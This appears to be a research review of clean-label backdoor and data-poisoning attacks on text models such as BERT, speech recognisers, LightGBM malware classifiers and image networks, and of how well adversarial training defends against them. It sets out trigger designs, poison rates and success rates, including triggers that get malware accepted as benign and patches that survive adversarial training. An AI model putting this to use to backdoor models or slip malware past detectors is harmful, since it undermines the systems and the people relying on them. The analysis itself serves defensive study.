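With random selection, inserted triggers worked well in short texts and hardly at all in long ones. The inserted string's 7% success rate on IMDB is no higher than BERT's ordinary error rate there. A few extra words make up a large part of a short text, but a long review gives the model plenty of other evidence for the correct label. This is consistent with a trigger being hard to learn when the model stays confident in the correct label, and with the simpler explanation that a long text dilutes the trigger at test time.

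Choosing hard reviews raised the inserted string's success rate on IMDB from 7% to 94%. The main obstacle had been getting the model to learn the trigger from easy reviews, as the sensitivity explanation would predict. It can't have been dilution at test time, because the test reviews were as long as before.

The rewriting triggers showed the opposite pattern, with biblical style doing much better on IMDB. A rewrite changes the whole text, however long it is. It may also blur the text's meaning enough to mislead a clean model, but Kirci and Gursoy don't report success rates for clean models.

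The probabilities show that difficult texts make better poisons. Because they are for the texts before the trigger is added, they don't show whether a trigger makes a text more difficult, and that part of the sensitivity explanation is untested for text.

### Speech

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *DRL-CLBA*, attacked models that recognise spoken keywords, speakers or emotions. They hid a sound in recordings from other classes to make triggered examples, then altered target-class recordings until a network's internal features for them resembled those of the triggered examples. The table compares their attack with two others, and its figures for each task are averages over the datasets and four victim networks. The single-tone attack is an audio attack that originally changed the labels, so they converted it into a clean-label attack. The universal adversarial perturbation attack was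 already clean-label, and they extended it to speech.

| Task | Classes | Single-tone trigger | Universal adversarial perturbation | Huang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10–35 | 45% | 80% | 89% |
| Speakers | 50 | 48% | 82% | 89% |
| Emotions | 5 | 29% | 66% | 80% |

The task with the fewest classes was the hardest to attack, which is further evidence that class count alone doesn't explain attack success. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because recordings of the same emotion vary more than recordings of the same word or speaker. The amount of poison may also matter. If their 0.8% poisoning rate is a share of the whole training set, it amounts to about 40% of one speaker's recordings but only 4% of one emotion's.

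Adversarial perturbations did much better than the single tone, which seems to support disruption, but another of their experiments is evidence against it. Their method alters the target-class recordings and rewards changes that leave a classifier's answer correct. When they removed this reward, the success rate fell on all four networks, by 5 to 13 points. If attacks worked by making the training examples hard to recognise, removing it should have helped.

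This isn't conclusive, because a model's answer can be correct even when its confidence is low. Huang and colleagues measured attack success and accuracy but not a clean model's confidence on the altered recordings, so the explanation remains untested for speech. They found that success on one keyword dataset varied from 79% to 90% with the choice of target word. Measuring retained confidence for each target word would be a good test, because the format, the number of classes and the networks all stay the same.

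### Malware

Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, used two datasets of Windows programs, EMBER 2018 and EMBER 2024. The datasets differ little in input format and class count, since both describe each program by about 2,500 numbers and have two classes, benign and malicious. The classifier was LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. The attack sets 17 or 19 of the numbers to fixed values in some benign programs, so that the model later accepts malware with the same values.

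The researchers poisoned either random benign programs or ones that resembled malware, and tried several ways of choosing the trigger's values. They counted only malware that the clean model had detected, so ordinary misses by that model don't inflate the results. Three of the methods gave these average success rates:

| Trigger values | 2018, random | 2024, random | 2018, malware-like | 2024, malware-like |
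|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 78% | 16% | 98% | 99% |
| Values that push the model towards "benign" | 75% | 17% | 89% | 93% |
| Values typical of benign programs | 6% | 3% | 43% | 67% |

When the poisoned programs were chosen at random, every method did much worse on the 2024 data, although that training set was larger and the poison rate was the same. The number of classes, the input format and the type of classifier can't explain the drop. The 2024 programs may be easier to tell apart, since the models made about a third fewer errors on them. When Utomo and colleagues instead poisoned programs that resembled malware, the gap between the datasets disappeared or reversed. This fits the idea that models ignore triggers on easy examples.

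Trigger values chosen to make a program look more benign should keep the clean model confident, yet they worked almost as well as rare values. They may have succeeded because they were unusual too. A standard outlier detector flagged more than 98% of the programs that contained them, but almost none of the programs with typical benign values. As with the checkerboard on photographs, a trigger's distinctiveness may matter more than how much it lowers the model's confidence.

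Utomo and colleagues don't report the clean model's confidence on triggered benign programs, so the sensitivity explanation is untested here as well. The error bound doesn't apply to LightGBM because it covers only neural networks. But retained confidence can be measured for any model that outputs probabilities, so an analyst could measure it on both datasets and see whether it is higher for the 2024 programs.

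## What happens when the victim is trained to resist perturbations

Comparing datasets changes many things at once. A more direct test of the sensitivity explanation is to keep the data and the attack the same and make the model less sensitive. The usual way to do this is adversarial training, in which a developer looks for the model that solves

minimise the sum of [max L(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r] over all training images x

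Here L is the usual loss, x′ is an altered copy of x, and r is the training radius, the perturbation budget during training. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. For each image, search for the change within the radius that most raises the current model's loss, usually with PGD.
3. Adjust the model to lower its loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels.
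4. Move on to the next batch and search again, because the adjusted model has different weak spots.

If the training set contains poisoned airplanes, the developer unknowingly alters those in the same way as the rest.

### What the explanation predicts

Adversarial training greatly improves resistance to the worst perturbations. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), Weng, Lee and Wu trained CIFAR-10 models on data containing a few poisoned images. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, the ordinary model classified 0% of the test images correctly and the adversarially trained model 49%. A trigger that works by disrupting airplanes should therefore disrupt an adversarially trained clean model much less, so retained confidence, the ε of the error bound, should rise. Once ε reaches 0.5, its term in the bound is at least 1, and the bound no longer guarantees the attacker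 any success. By Xiang and colleagues' reasoning, the attack should then do worse.

The bound can't prove that adversarial training will stop the attack, because an attack can succeed without a guarantee. Adversarially trained models also fit their training data less closely, which probably removes the guarantee on its own. When the attacker poisons a tenth of the airplanes in CIFAR-10, the bound multiplies the victim's average shortfall on its training data by 400. If the victim misclassifies 1% of its training images, that shortfall is at least 0.005 and adds at least 2 to the bound, making the bound uninformative even if ε is zero.

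A simpler reason to expect failure is that, if the trigger fits within the training radius, a triggered frog is one of the altered frogs that the victim is trained to classify as "frog". If the victim's robust accuracy on the other classes is 80%, no trigger of that size can succeed on more than 20% of those images. This limit depends on the victim's robustness on frogs, not on retained confidence, which is measured on airplanes with a clean model.

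### Faint triggers

Yu and colleagues tested eight clean-label attacks against adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 10% of the target class, limited every trigger to 16/255 and trained a ResNet-18 at a radius of 8/255. This report has not yet described two of the attacks, Hidden Trigger and Invisible Poison. Hidden Trigger alters target-class images so that a network's internal features for them resemble those of triggered images, and Invisible Poison converts an ordinary trigger into faint noise.

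| Attack | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, adversarial training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' combined trigger | 93% | 15% | 83% |
| Hidden Trigger | 75% | 14% | 83% |
| Invisible Poison | 73% | 11% | 84% |
| Two-phase attack | 70% | 10% | 84% |
| Sleeper Agent | 61% | 14% | 83% |
| Refool | 54% | 13% | 85% |
| Narcissus | 50% | 13% | 83% |
| Turner and colleagues' attack | 23% | 13% | 83% |

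These rates would be about 10% if the attack had no effect, so even the 15% corresponds to only about 6% of the images from other classes. The defence lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, from the 93% of an ordinary clean model. An attack that Yu and colleagues adapted to the defence reached an ASR of 34%.

The sensitivity explanation predicts this result, but other defences produced it too. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean images, the success rates of the same eight attacks fell to 10–13%, with accuracy at 85–90%. Training with noisy, size-limited updates, a method from privacy research, lowered the success rates to 12–18%. Neither method is designed to keep a clean model confident when a trigger appears. Yu and colleagues also say they designed their trigger mainly for ordinary training. A trigger computed on an ordinary surrogate may work poorly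 on an adversarially trained victim, regardless of the clean model's confidence.

### Visible patches

Weng and colleagues got the opposite result with a visible patch. They added the patch to the bottom-right corner of some target-class images, leaving the correct labels and the rest of each image unchanged. They report a 5% poison rate, which on ImageNet must be a share of the target class, since each class is only 0.1% of the data.

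| Dataset | Patch (pixels) | Training radius | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | ASR, ordinary | ASR, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 × 3 | 30% of brightness range | 99% | 99% | 17% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 | 8/255 | 90% | 79% | 64% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 21 × 21 | 8/255 | 72% | 56% | 4% | 65% |

Training the victim to resist perturbations also raised the ASR for other versions of the attack. On CIFAR-10, the ASR rose from 31% to 70% with a single-pixel patch, and from 15% to 89% with the original patch at a poison rate of 1%. Another training method, which comes with a mathematical guarantee of robustness, raised the ASR on MNIST from 36% to 92%.

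Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features each kind of model uses. Ordinary models rely partly on faint patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can erase. Adversarial training makes those patterns useless, so the model depends more on features that survive, such as large shapes. A high-contrast patch survives too, and it appears only on images of the target class. In its summary of the reviews, NeurIPS, which published the paper, favored this narrower reading, that robust models use different features and so more readily pick up triggers consistent with a class, over a general trade-off.

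As a control, Weng and colleagues also trained models with denoising layers, which smooth a network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, using these layers without adversarial training left accuracy under PGD at 0% but raised the ASR from 64% to 99.6%. Something other than robustness can therefore raise the ASR as much as adversarial training did, although the layers had no such effect on MNIST or ImageNet.

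The patch results may still be consistent with the idea that models learn triggers from hard images, because adversarial training makes every image harder. An image's influence on training depends on the model's confidence after the PGD search has altered the image. Suppose a model gives a triggered airplane a probability of 0.80 for "airplane", which falls to 0.45 after the alteration. The airplane's influence, 1 minus that probability, rises from 0.20 to 0.55. If the patch survives the alteration, training pushes the model strongly to learn it. Retained confidence, which is 0.80 in this example, doesn't reflect this increase because it measures the effect of the trigger but not of the changes made during training.

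Retained confidence may even have fallen in these experiments, because a small corner patch probably disturbs neither model much and the adversarially trained models were less accurate to begin with on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A fall would make the higher ASRs consistent with Xiang and colleagues' explanation. On MNIST, however, the ASR rose by 50 points even though accuracy hardly changed.

### Trigger type, labels and training radius

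Differences between triggers explain much of the disagreement. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained ResNet-18 models at several radii and tested them against both patches and triggers that cover the whole image. One whole-image attack faintly blends a cartoon picture into images and changes their labels. Its ASR was 98% with ordinary training and 5% with adversarial training at only 4/255, while accuracy fell from 95% to 87%. Training with random noise that lowered accuracy by as much left the ASR at 57%, so the defence worked much better with adversarial perturbations than with random ones.

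By contrast, the patch's ASR rose with the training radius, reaching 100% at 12/255. The patch was tested with correct labels and 0.5% of the training set poisoned (5% of the target class). Its ASR dropped to nearly zero at 16/255, but accuracy was then only about 70%. The table compares these results with the others for CIFAR-10. The faint stripes come from the journal version of the paper, to which Gao and colleagues added more attacks.

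| Trigger | Labels | Training radius | ASR after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended cartoon (Gao and colleagues) | Changed | 4/255 | 5% |
| Eight faint triggers (Yu and colleagues) | Correct | 8/255 | 10–15% |
| Faint stripes (Gao and colleagues) | Correct | 12/255 | near 0% |
| Patch (Weng and colleagues) | Correct | 8/255 | 99.9% |
| Patch (Gao and colleagues) | Correct | 12/255 | 100% |
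| Patch (Gao and colleagues) | Correct | 16/255 | near 0% |
| Patch (Weng and colleagues) | Correct | 16/255 | 100% |

Turner and colleagues' attack gives the closest comparison, because it has been tested both with a visible trigger and with one limited to small pixel changes. Gao and colleagues used its usual trigger, a visible patch in each corner, and found that adversarial training with a pixel budget defended poorly against it. When Yu and colleagues limited the trigger to 16/255, adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate to 13%, but the rate was only 23% without any defence.

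Label policy can't explain the split, since correct labels appear on both sides, but it does affect how strong the defence has to be. Gao and colleagues also tried spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels instead of changing their brightness. The two smallest budgets they tested were enough against patches with correct labels. Patches with changed labels needed a larger budget, and even that failed when the poison rate was 10%.

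It is still unclear how the training radius affects the attack. Gao and colleagues argue that Weng and colleagues' conclusion was incomplete because it overlooked larger radii. But in their supplement, Weng and colleagues report an ASR of 100% at 16/255, the radius at which Gao and colleagues' attack collapsed. The networks, patches and details of the PGD search differed, and nobody has shown which difference matters. Gao and colleagues' model may also have partly stopped predicting the target class. Something similar happened when Weng and colleagues removed suspicious training images on ImageNet. The ASR dropped from 65% to 12%, but the share of ordinary target-class images that the model recognised also dropped, from 38% to 8%. A low ASR is therefore easier to interpret alongside the accuracy on the target class.

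### How adversarial training disrupts the trigger

Adversarial training can also stop a model from learning a faint trigger. Suppose the victim has begun to link the trigger to "airplane". On a poisoned airplane image, PGD searches for the change that most lowers the probability of "airplane", and subtracting the trigger does that. At a radius of 8/255, the search can cancel all of a trigger that changes pixels by 8 levels and half of one that changes them by 16.

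For a frog image, the most damaging change may be to add the trigger. The model then trains on frogs that carry something like the trigger but are still labeled "frog", and a clean-label attack normally keeps such examples out of the training set. Neither effect requires the clean model to be confident on triggered airplanes. Both are much weaker for a high-contrast patch, because a change of 8 or even 16 brightness levels can neither remove the patch nor add it.

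Spatial adversarial training also helps distinguish the two explanations. With the smallest budget, it cut the success rate of the clean-label patch attack to about 0%, with accuracy at about 85%. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving the pixels distorts the patch, so the model has no consistent pattern to learn. The same training failed against the blended cartoon, which covers the whole image. If the defence worked only by making models less sensitive, it would be hard to explain why moving pixels stops a patch while changing their brightness strengthens it.

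Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses a related defence mathematically. For a small radius r, with the size of a change measured as ordinary distance, the worst loss near an image is approximately

max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + r‖∇L(x)‖

so adversarial training roughly amounts to penalising the gradient of the loss. Granziol adds a penalty on the squared gradient instead, with strength κ. For kernel regression, a simplified model of very wide networks, he proves that a stronger penalty always makes the model fit its training data less closely. The effect is greatest on the parts of the model's function that change quickly as the input changes. In the analysis, the model keeps a share

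s(ω) = a / (a + λ + κω²)

of a component with frequency ω, where a is the component's natural weight and λ is an ordinary smoothing term. With a = 1, λ = 0 and κ = 0.1, the model keeps 91% of a component at frequency 1 but only 9% at frequency 10. A backdoor with a small trigger needs the output to change sharply over a short distance, so it depends on the components that the penalty suppresses.

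### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Granziol's experiments suggest that this protection can be temporary. He poisoned 2% of the training images with an L-shaped patch, changed their labels and trained deep networks for either 90 or 450 passes through the data:

| Penalty strength κ | Accuracy, 90 passes | ASR, 90 passes | Accuracy, 450 passes | ASR, 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 81% | 82% | 84% | 88% |
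| 30,000 | 79% | 72% | 82% | 82% |
| 100,000 | 75% | 7% | 79% | 71% |

With the strongest penalty, longer training raised accuracy by four points but also raised the ASR from 7% to 71%. The penalty delayed the learning of the trigger more than it prevented it. We don't know whether the same happens with adversarial training and correct labels, but this result is a reason to check whether Yu and colleagues' 10–15% holds after longer training.

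Adversarial training still works very well in some settings. In *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a backdoor succeeded every time with ordinary training and at most 5% of the time with adversarial training. At a poison rate of 5%, the adversarially trained model's training error was 7%, compared with 2% without poison. The rise matches the share of poisoned examples, as if the model had learned everything except them. That can happen when poisoned examples have false labels, but the model can fit a poisoned airplane image that is correctly labelled without relying on the trigger.

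The clearest recent exception is in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), where adversarial training made three kinds of network more robust on CIFAR-10 but did not lower the ASR of a trigger made from an adversarial perturbation. Robustness to perturbations therefore doesn't stop every such trigger, and the division between faint triggers and patches is only a rough guide. The wider literature hasn't settled on a rule either. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites five experimental studies of the trade-off and summarizes their general finding cautiously, saying that models that resist certain adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors.

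None of these studies reports retained confidence for an adversarially trained clean model, so they test the sensitivity explanation only indirectly. Gao and colleagues' patch would allow a more direct test, because its attack success rate rose as the training radius grew to 12/255 and then collapsed by 16/255. If retained confidence controls success, it should fall as the radius grows to 12/255 and rise steeply by 16/255. Checking this would require only clean models trained at each radius and a set of target-class images with the patch added.
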